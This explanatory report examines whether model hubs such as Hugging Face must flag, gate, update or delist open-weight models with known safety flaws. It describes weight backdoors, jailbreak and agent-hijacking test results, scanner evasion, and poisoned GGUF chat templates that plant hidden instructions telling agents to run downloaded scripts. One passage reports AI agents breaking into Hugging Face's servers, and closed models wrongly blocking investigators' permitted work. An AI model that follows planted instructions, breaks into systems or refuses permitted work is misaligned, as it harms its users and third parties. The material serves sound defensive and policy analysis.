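# Platform duties to update, flag or remove AI models with known safety flaws

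## How open models reach their users and what a hub controls

An AI language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and suitable software can run the model. Companies offer models to the public in two ways. A hosted model stays on the company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT or Claude. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machine.

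Safety flaws are harder to fix in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Suppose researchers discover that a certain string of characters makes a model explain how to build a weapon when it would otherwise refuse. The company behind a hosted model can correct it once, and every user gets the corrected model with their next request. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected file, but everyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

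An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open-source" one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most open models come without the code and data used to produce them. Outsiders can run such a model and train it further, but they can't rebuild it from scratch to remove a flaw.

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from a model hub, a website that hosts other people's models for the public to download. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces these sites to older services for sharing computer code, such as SourceForge (1999) and GitHub (2008). Civitai is a hub for models that generate images. The dominant hub for most other purposes is Hugging Face, which began in New York in 2016 as a language-technology start-up building chatbots. *The ATOM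 Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, treats Hugging Face as the primary destination for open models and uses its download counts as the main measure of adoption.

In early September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the platform to share more than 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it. Investors valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, according to Hajdari (2026), in *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to every model builder. But the US Justice Department has been looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which AI models reach their users, according to two unnamed people in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources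 say*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, but the companies still expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026).

### From the developer's upload to a laptop

Suppose a small laboratory has trained a chat model with seven billion weights and wants to give it away. Until it uploads anything, the laboratory has complete control and can retrain the model, delay its release or drop it.

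An engineer at the laboratory opens an account on Hugging Face, creates a repository (a folder for the files of one project), chooses a licence and uploads the weights. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* sets out these steps. None of them requires anyone at the company to approve the model, although automatic scans check the files for malicious code. Each time the engineer saves a batch of changes, the repository records a "commit", a fixed state of all the files with its own identifier. Here, "version" means a commit, which other software can name and download.

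The repository keeps its whole history, so if the laboratory later uploads corrected weights, anyone can still get the flawed version by its identifier. To withdraw that version, the laboratory has to take a more drastic step, such as making the whole repository private. Other users then get a "not found" error and can no longer copy it, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. At this stage the laboratory and the hub both hold the model. The laboratory can change or hide it, and the hub can take it down.

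Some people then download the model by clicking a button on its page, but much of the traffic comes from programs. A developer writes a line of code that names the repository, and the program fetches the files when it runs. By default it takes the latest version, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, though the developer can "pin" a particular version by naming its commit. Engineers pin versions because an unannounced change in a model can break the software around it. But if the laboratory uploads corrected weights, a pinned program continues to request and receive the flawed version, while an unpinned one gets the correction the next time it checks.

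Some commercial set-ups go back to the hub quite often. On the Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models for companies that run AI on Dell machines, Hugging Face has been moving customers to software packages that leave out the weights and download them at start-up. If the hub blocked a model, a new machine with such a package would have no model to run. On an ordinary laptop, by contrast, the files are saved in a cache, a storage folder that is usually in the user's home directory and that, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, many programs share. The cache stores each download under its commit identifier, so a careful user could check which version is on the machine. The developer can also set the program to use only local files, so that it doesn't need to contact the hub.

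Once a model has been downloaded to a laptop, only the laptop's owner can delete or replace that copy. The laboratory that developed the model has few legal means to recall it. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public grants every other user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use, copy and adapt the contents through the service. Users who close their accounts can expect Hugging Face to delete their repositories within about 90 days, but not the copies that others have made. The model's own licence usually grants similar rights. Among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% carried permissive open-source licences, which give broad and unconditional rights to use, modify and pass on the files. They add that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or remedy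 what happens downstream.

Our laboratory's model is too big for many laptops, because its seven billion weights take up two bytes each, or 14 gigabytes in total. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, ours would take up about 3.5 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Enthusiasts routinely quantize other people's models and upload the results. Each compressed copy is a derivative, a model that someone has made from another. Further training (fine-tuning) and merging two models into one also produce derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes sprawling family trees that vary widely in size and shape.

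The compressed copy has its own repository, under its maker's account. Even developers who compress their own models should use a separate repository, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. If the laboratory corrects or hides its original, the compressed copy therefore stays unchanged. The laboratory also can't rely on the hub's records to find every copy, because the link between a derivative and its parent depends on a field that the uploader fills in, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. Only the hub and the enthusiast who made the compressed copy can withdraw it from the site. Hubs come up in discussions of unsafe open models mainly because only a hub has authority over both the original and every derivative on its site.

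A user also needs a program to run the model. llama.cpp, a popular choice for ordinary computers, shares Hugging Face's cache layout, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. Ollama has its own library of models, so its maker is also a distributor. Among apps built on models without refusals, Ollama seems to be a bigger channel than Hugging Face. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined such apps and found Ollama in 43% of their description files and direct Hugging Face downloads in 14%. If Hugging Face took down a model that was also in Ollama's library, users could still download it from Ollama with one command.

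Finally, a person or company, called the deployer, builds an app on the model, such as a homework helper for schools. The pupils are the end users. The deployer may run the model on its own computers or rent the service from a cloud host, a company that runs open models for customers. Either way, the pupils use a hosted model and have no access to the weights. The deployer can swap the model for another overnight or put a filter in front of it, and a cloud host can replace its copy for every customer who hasn't asked to stay on a particular version. Both have more power over a flawed model in daily use than the laboratory that made it, but they may not hear about the flaw.

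### Flag, gate, update, delist

A hub that learns of a dangerous flaw in a version it distributes can respond in four ways. It can flag the version, marking it as unsafe or outdated while leaving it available. It can gate the version, releasing the files only to people who identify themselves, accept terms or get approval. It can arrange an update that replaces the flawed version with a corrected one. Or it can delist the version by removing it or blocking its download. The table shows how each action affects the people and programs further down the chain.

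| Action | Visitor to the model's page | Program that downloads automatically | Copies on users' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Sees a warning and can go on | Gets the files as before | No change |
| Gate | Must identify themselves, accept terms or get approval | Needs the credentials of a user with access | No change |
| Update | Finds the corrected version first | Gets the corrected version, unless it names the old one | No change until the software fetches again |
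| Delist | Can't get the files | Gets an error | No change |

Hugging Face uses "flagging" in a different sense from this report. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, users flag a model by reporting that it may break the site's rules. The company's nearest equivalent to a warning label is a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which displays a notice that visitors can click past. The tag is meant to spare people violent and sexual material they didn't ask for, so it would be a poor way to tell an engineer that a particular version has a security flaw.

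Gating slows people down, but it also gives a model's authors a list of people to contact if a flaw turns up later. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, anyone who wants a gated model must share a username and email address with its authors, so they have a list that the developer of an ungated model lacks.

A hub can't readily update a model alone. Hugging Face's terms allow only the owner of a public repository, or members of the owner's organisation, to change it. According to a passage of Hugging Face's content policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors platforms' terms, the company can respond to a report by asking the uploader for modifications, lowering the model's ranking, adding an audience tag, disabling access or suspending the account. A separate Hugging Face list, for models that its community considers high-risk, adds gating and asking the owner to make the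 model private. Neither list includes replacing a model's weights. The first is expressly incomplete, so Hugging Face may be able to do more, but ordinarily a repair has to come from the developer. If the developer has lost interest or gone out of business, the hub can still flag, restrict or remove the model.

Hugging Face considered several of these options in an early case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded the result, GPT-4chan, to the site. As Gorwa and Veale recount, the chief executive, Clément Delangue, stepped in three days later. He was at first willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the features that let visitors try it on the site or deploy it with one click. Staff later decided to block access. GPT-4chan was hateful by design,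 so it had no mistake that a patch could fix. But the company still used the strongest option it had, before any of its content policies covered the situation.

### Whether a hub may act, and whether it must

Hugging Face's contract terms permit it to act against a flawed model. They let it remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern. The clause dates from 2022 at the latest and was still in the 5 May 2026 version, according to ConductAtlas' *Content Removal and Account Termination at Sole Discretion*. An uploader who accepts those terms has little ground under them to complain about a removal, though statutes may also require notice or a right of appeal.

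Nothing in Hugging Face's terms obliges it to act on a model with a known safety flaw. It provides its service and everything on it "as is", and the 2022 text caps its liability to free users at $50, except in cases of gross negligence or recklessness. A user might argue that a hub that ignored a credible report of a dangerous flaw falls under one of these exceptions, but that would be a claim for damages after the event, which is a weak substitute for a duty to act. Legislators hadn't filled this gap when Gorwa and Veale surveyed the field in 2024. They found that hubs fell between the laws on online platforms and the laws on AI, and largely regulated themselves. One difficulty they identify is that rules for illegal posts and videos fit models badly, because a model is a tool as well as a piece of content.

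The case for a duty rests on the hub's position in the distribution chain. New users keep arriving there, as do programs that fetch a model without anyone looking at its page. The hub can also act on derivatives that the original developer can't touch. It has detailed data on demand as well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for example, uses Hugging Face's complete record of downloads since June 2020. But download counts don't show how many copies are still running, and none of the four actions reaches a file already on someone's laptop. What a duty could achieve therefore depends heavily on timing. If a hub acts in the first days after a release, it may keep a flawed version from most of the people who would have downloaded it. Two years later, with hundreds of derivatives in circulation and a copy in another company's library, the same action protects far fewer people.

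A duty is workable only if it begins when the hub knows of a flaw that someone has found in a particular version of a model. No hub can guarantee the safety of 3 million models, and nearly all of them will do something undesirable if a user tries hard enough.

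## What counts as a known, unpatched flaw in a model

Any rule that obliges a hub to act on flawed models must first define a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it very broadly, as any condition or behaviour that makes it possible to break a written or unwritten policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. That definition suits a reporting form, because an unnecessary report takes little time to read, but it is too broad for a duty to warn or delist, since nearly every model would meet it.

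A flaw in a particular version of a model is "known" once the hub or the developer has found it or received a report of it. "Unpatched" is harder to define. A hosted model is unpatched until the company behind it installs a fix. With an open-weight model, a fix may be impossible, possible but not yet made, or available in a new version while people still download the old one. Which of these applies depends largely on the kind of flaw.

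| Flaw | Who suffers | Does a test give a yes-or-no answer? | Can a patch exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the model file | Whoever opens the file | Usually | Yes |
| Hidden behaviour in the weights, such as a backdoor | Unwitting users | Only if the tester knows what sets it off | Sometimes |
| Weak resistance to misuse | Mostly third parties, but users too if an attacker hijacks the model | No, it gives a rate | In part, and anyone with the weights can undo it |
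| Fault in the training data | Often the people who appear in the data | Yes, if the data are available | Usually only by training a new model |
| Guardrails removed on purpose (disputed) | Mostly third parties | Often, because many makers label such models | No, but the unaltered original exists |

### Malicious code in the file

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also carry program instructions. Loading a file saved in Pickle, a common data format in the Python programming language, can run any code the file's author put in it. The person who downloaded the file may then lose passwords or control of their machine. According to Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, this flaw isn't in the model itself, and converting the file to a safe format removes the risk.

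Hidden malicious code should be the easiest kind of flaw for a hub to deal with. It has no legitimate users, the hub's scanners already look for it, and removing it needn't change how the model behaves. But a study of related software suggests that hubs don't always act even on clear reports. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public apps, of which 938,602 were on Hugging Face and the rest on two similar platforms, Replicate and ModelScope. These apps are small web programs that let visitors use a model in a browser, so the study concerns the code around models and not the weights.

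Gu and colleagues found 27 apps with backdoors, which here means code that, for example, lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Some had been online for more than a year. In one app, a single line of code let anyone run commands through a web request, and another user had copied the whole app, including the backdoor. The team reported all 27 to the platforms, which had removed eight by the time of the paper. Some of the other 19 may have been less clear-cut, since the team distinguishes confirmed backdoors from suspicious code that someone had disguised. Even so, removing only eight is a poor response to specific reports from identifiable researchers.

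The study also found 139,475 apps, about 14% of the total, running old versions of Gradio, a popular toolkit for building such apps. Each of those versions had at least one publicly listed flaw that could let an attacker run code, and the owners hadn't updated even though newer versions were available. The study counted version numbers and didn't try to break into the apps, so some may not be open to attack.

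### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A backdoor can also sit in the model's weights. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark in an image, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. Nvidia gives the example of an image classifier that mislabels any picture containing a hidden trigger. Attackers can plant a backdoor by slipping malicious examples into the training data. The model file contains no malicious code, so a scanner that looks for code would miss the backdoor. The victims are the companies that build on the model and the people who use their products.

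Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually confirm the backdoor in minutes by running the model with and without it. Without the trigger, they would have to search a practically unlimited number of inputs, and finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. A hub therefore depends on the person who reports the backdoor to supply the trigger. It may also have to keep the trigger secret, because publishing it would show other attackers how to use the backdoor.

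If the developer kept a version from before the tampering, that version can serve as the patch. Otherwise the developer has to retrain the model and hope the backdoor is gone. Its removal is hard to confirm for the same reason the backdoor was hard to find. Models derived from the tampered one may also inherit the backdoor.

Some hidden behaviour arises without an attacker. For instance, a model can memorise private information from its training data and repeat it when someone asks in the right way. Nvidia regards this as a statistical property of models, and says app makers should control it by filtering inputs and outputs. That may work for a company with engineers, but a person who runs the model by itself on a laptop has no such filter.

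### Weak resistance to misuse

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets around those refusals. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

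CAISI also tested whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, could be hijacked. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

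The two weaknesses harm different people, so a corrected version could protect many honest users from hijacking while doing much less to protect the public from determined misuse. A company whose agent gives away passwords has good reason to install the new version, but someone who wants help with a bomb would rather keep the old one.

Neither test gives a yes-or-no answer. The 8% figure is a comparison, and CAISI named no rate at which a model becomes defective. Results can also conflict for a single model, as they did for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software and had no overtly malicious framing.

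The hijacking results were also mixed. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted for longer than other open-weight models when CAISI's software tailored attacks to it, though not for as long as closed American models. A hub could conclude that GLM-5.2 has a safety flaw or that it doesn't, depending on which test it used. The hub would also need to check which version the result applied to. CAISI ran a compressed version of the Hugging Face weights on its own servers, and it warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

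When CAISI (2026) published its GLM-5.2 results, it pointed out that people who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it scores. It therefore treats its figures as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, goes further and calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless". He is roughly right about users who want to remove the safeguards, but wrong about users who want protection from hijackers and have no reason to touch them.

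A developer might get more lasting protection by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Early research suggests that filtering out content about making biological weapons makes a model less likely to give harmful answers. But the filtering has to happen before training, so to fix a model already on a hub this way, the developer would have to train a new one.

### Faults in the training data

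Sometimes the flaw is in the model's training data. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, was trained on a dataset in which researchers later found images of child sexual abuse. Training on those images wrongs the people in them even if nobody ever uses the model to do harm.

A researcher with access to the training dataset can often determine whether it contains a particular image. But Chae and colleagues found that most open models are released without their training data. Outsiders then have to guess from the model's output, which is rarely conclusive. With abuse images, even possessing the evidence may be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems offer guidance on this. Their own form doesn't accept such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

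A developer can quickly delete the images from the dataset, but the existing weights will still reflect them. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model on clean data, which many developers can't afford and a hub can't do for them. A model trained on poisoned data that plants a trigger belongs in the backdoor category, because the harm comes through the model's behaviour.

### Models altered to stop refusing

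Some people remove the guardrails from open-weight models and upload the results. Hugging Face listed about 600 such models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The later figure is about 0.2% of the models on the site. The count covers only models made with one popular method, so the full total is higher. It is probably less than double, because NCITE, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that models made this way outnumber those stripped by other means.

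Whether a model with its guardrails removed has a flaw depends on whose policy one applies. The model breaks the original developer's policy but works as whoever modified it intended. The hub's rules may or may not forbid it.

The evidence that "uncensored" AI models are dangerous is alarming but anecdotal. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used one to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, worries more about encouragement. He describes models that respond to the idea of a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, and fears what that could do to someone with no other social contact. Better evidence will be hard to get, because people run these models on their own machines without an internet connection.

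Modified models also have legitimate uses. Hunter himself says that law enforcement may use one to simulate terrorist attacks, and the head of an AI security company told NPR that such models help catch bad actors and aid cybersecurity research. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing guardrails, argues that AI models are tools like search engines and that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what people may ask. Refusals can also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, leading closed models blocked its investigators' work because they misclassified it as an attack. CBS News reports that the company turned to open-weight models for help, but doesn't say that anyone had stripped those models' guardrails.

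It makes little sense to call a model with its guardrails removed "unpatched", because the original version, which still refuses, already exists. Users who chose the modified version already know the guardrails are missing, so a warning would not help them. A hub has to decide whether to host such models at all, which is a question about what content it permits. A duty to act on flaws would still apply if one of these models also contained something its users didn't know about, such as malicious code.

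### How a flaw comes to light

Many flaws first become public by accident or on a whim. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers often don't know where to report a problem with an AI model, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media. Developers don't always respond to those posts. When the research group FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its *Security Stress Test* (2026), a jailbreak that someone had shared online for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one, so the flaw was public and still unpatched after a major release.

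Choosing how to report a flaw properly is confusing. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. None is run by a model hub, and only three accept anonymous reports. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Developers' forms cover only their own products, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it several times.

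Most of the forms also record a model's name but do not reliably record its version. Developers told the researchers that they need the version to fix a problem. A hub needs it even more, because if a report names only "DeepSeek" or "Llama", staff must guess which of many repositories and commits to act on.

Governments have become another source. After the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and its parent agency, NIST, lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed people in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026). CAISI was publishing again by mid-July, but a hub can hardly base its procedures on a source that officials can stop from publishing.

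One of the July reports came out unusually early, so a hub could have read it before hosting the model it assessed. Moonshot planned to release the weights of its Kimi K3 model by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

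Government testers examine only a few models, though, and will rarely test the thousands of derivatives that hobbyists upload. CAISI focuses on Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate the leading ones. The press release on DeepSeek quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's measurements may be sound, but a hub can't infer from its choice of models where the worst flaws are.

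Developers could find more flaws themselves. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. So a model may have no known flaws only because nobody has tested it properly. A duty that begins when a hub or developer learns of a flaw could make this worse by giving them a reason not to look.

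Real incidents fill few of the gaps. Anthropic could detect and ban people who used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, because Claude runs on systems it oversees. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users this way, so it is likely to hear of an incident only if a victim, the police or a journalist traces the harm back to the model.

### Public numbers for software flaws

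Software engineers track known flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each flaw a public number and description so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. The programme published 48,171 numbers in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of about 70,000 for 2026. To count the apps with outdated versions of Gradio, Gu and colleagues looked up the versions affected by five of these numbered flaws and compared them with the versions the apps were using. No comparable list exists for jailbreaks or backdoors in a model's weights, so a hub cannot run the same check across its 3 million models.

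Nvidia, which is now buying Hugging Face, argues that model weights should generally stay outside the CVE system. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability must break a product's guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Nvidia would also require that the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks such a guarantee, and that the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE number to help people fix it. It argues that almost no flaw meets these tests, since hostile prompts can defeat any model and the fix usually belongs in the surrounding software. Its one exception is a model that someone has deliberately backdoored by poisoning its training data, because the poisoned weights are a distinct object that people can track.

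The argument works well for weaknesses that all models share to a similar degree, but less well for large differences between models. If one model goes along with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak and others with 8%, a company choosing between them would benefit from a public record of the difference, with or without a CVE number. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks makes no exception for poisoning, which it places outside CVE's traditional categories along with other attacks on how models process information. Nvidia would leave most such problems to the makers of apps, but Palo Alto Networks wants the existing system for sharing information about vulnerabilities to connect with efforts to catalogue AI flaws.

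The people who run CVE have struggled with the same question. In January 2025 their AI working group asked members which AI flaws should get a CVE number and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program (2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook covering, among other things, malicious code that runs when a model loads. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications, not in models. The programme's attention has since moved to the many flaws that AI systems now find in ordinary software, which the people who check reports are struggling to keep up with. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on this in July 2026.

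The most developed alternative is FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Shayne Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026. It builds on a 2025 proposal, also led by Longpre, to accept reports of all kinds of AI flaws, not only security holes. The form has six required fields and asks at the start whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It then produces a software-readable report that the person reporting can send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Hugging Face helped develop the system, and one of the four lead authors works there.

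FLARE-AI would spare researchers a lot of duplicate paperwork, but its designers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also leave for later work the flaws that a model passes to its derivatives, which matter a great deal to hubs. The system keeps no central record of its own. Public databases of AI flaws and incidents exist, but the person reporting chooses who receives each report. If two hubs host the same backdoored version of a model, a detailed warning may reach only one of them.

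## Warnings, safety labels and pointers to newer versions

Flagging is the mildest of a hub's four possible responses to a flawed model. Hugging Face already flags models automatically for one kind of flaw, malicious code in their files. Its experience is the best guide to how a warning system works across 3 million models.

### From upload to warning

Suppose the small laboratory from earlier uploads its chat model to Hugging Face. The upload is a commit, which triggers a scan, as every commit does. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, checks each file, which gets an "ok" or "infected" badge within a few minutes. If any file is marked "infected", visitors to the repository see a warning. Visitors can't tell whether a file with no badge is still waiting for its scan or the scan failed.

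Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again. But a program pinned to the earlier commit may still be able to fetch the file.

ClamAV may also check less than this description suggests. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security article, reports, citing Hugging Face's documentation, that the platform scans only files under 2 GB. The laboratory's model is about 3.5 GB even after compression, so under that limit a scanner would skip the weights if they were in a single file.

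ClamAV doesn't detect attacks that use Pickle, a format that can run code when someone loads a file, so Hugging Face runs a second scan on Pickle files. This scan lists the outside functions the file would import and highlights suspicious ones, without running the code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes this check as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

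The site also displays results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog and, since October 2025, from VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files. When scanners disagree, the site uses the most severe result as the overall label (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*).

A warning usually leaves the model available. In 2024, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Hugging Face flagged most problems without removing the model. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), people browsing the site see a small tag next to an unsafe file. A program that fetches the file by name does not open the page where the tag appears.

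Hugging Face still does more than its competitors. Digregorio and colleagues compared the documentation of five hubs and found active scanning only on Hugging Face. Kaggle relied mainly on running models in isolated online notebooks, which doesn't protect someone who downloads a model to a laptop. TensorFlow Hub, now part of Kaggle, and Keras Hub relied on standard file formats. PyTorch Hub fetched code from GitHub and ran it without any automated check. Some of these hubs may scan files without saying so, but users can't rely on checks they don't know about. The comparison also left out Ollama and Civitai.

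### False alarms and missed malware

Hugging Face labelled as unsafe a model published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's centre for responding to computer security incidents. The model rates the severity of software vulnerabilities. In a post on the company's forum, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, CIRCL said it was "pretty sure" the warning was a mistake and asked whom to notify. Another user, who didn't know the procedure either, pointed to the general email address in the documentation. CIRCL could be wrong about the warning, but if a national computer security centre has to ask on a forum how to contest one, a hobbyist will probably struggle too.

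False alarms are hard to avoid because some harmless models contain code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that JFrog's scanner checks such code for malicious uses, so that it doesn't flag a file just for containing code. But according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's own security product doesn't, and the reverse also happens.

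Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners with Hugging Face's permission. They uploaded seven files with working attacks and four harmless ones, all for the machine-learning tools Keras and Skops. The final labels were often wrong.

| Files | Labelled "Unsafe" | Labelled "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with working attacks | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both false alarms came from harmless files with a "Lambda layer", a Keras feature that lets developers put their own code in a model. The two attacks labelled "Safe" used Skops, a file format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a more secure way to share models. None of the scanners supported Skops. The Pickle scanner also relied too heavily on file names. It caught a malicious file with a name ending in ".pkl" but labelled the same file "not a pickle" when the ending was ".skops".

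The researchers chose these files to probe weak points, so the table doesn't show how often labels are wrong across the site. But they ran the test several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, when real attackers could also have been using them. The "Safe" labels are particularly troubling because "Not checked" would have been accurate and might have prompted a cautious user to look more closely.

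An attacker can also evade a scanner that supports the file format. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (February 2025) reported on two models that gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer. Whoever made them had deliberately broken the Pickle files. The malicious code ran before the loading program reached the broken part, but Hugging Face's scanner reported an error and missed the dangerous functions. The models seem to have gone unnoticed for more than eight months. Hugging Face then removed them and improved the scanner.

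In November 2026 an independent researcher found attacks that none of these checks had caught. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. Five were malicious, or about one in 650,000. All five used GGUF, a format popular with people who run compressed models on their own computers.

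Along with the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a "chat template", a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window, and the attackers used it in two ways.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two models with a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that programs such as llama.cpp ignore. The templates were clean at first, but on 26 November, two to four days after the upload, the attacker changed them so that the models would begin every answer with a line of code. A user who copied that line into Windows' command tool would extract and start the trojan, which could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

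The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

Antivirus and Pickle scanners did not flag the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). In one Mir2k file, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. The altered templates contained no malware. Promptfoo's *Chat template hidden instructions* notes that poisoned templates pass hubs' standard scans because they are valid template code.

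KIberblick found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, although an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama. Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The count had risen by 379 to 2,807 before the takedown, 黃 reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, for the Hong Kong news site HK01. A person or program can download a file several times, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

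Warnings are common, even though malware on this scale is rare. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or roughly one model for every 27 repositories. The two searches looked for different things, so the difference in their results doesn't mean that most of Protect AI's findings are errors. But a developer who keeps seeing warnings on models that turn out to be harmless will probably start to ignore the warnings. Digregorio and colleagues raise the same concern about the Lambda-layer alarms.

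### What a clean scan leaves out

These scanners all look for malicious code, and none tests how the model behaves. A model that is vulnerable to a common jailbreak, or has a backdoor in its weights, could pass every scan. An attacker can also craft a model that behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once compressed, so testing the original's behaviour wouldn't necessarily reveal problems in its derivatives.

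Templates are easier to check than weights because they are readable text. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* argues that anyone who reads a poisoned template can spot the added instructions, but that few people treat templates as a security risk. Of more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, only about 2,600 had distinct templates. Reviewing those by hand would be tedious but feasible. Düzgün's scan, which according to ThreatRoundup covered 572,184 templates, suggests that a hub could automate most of the work.

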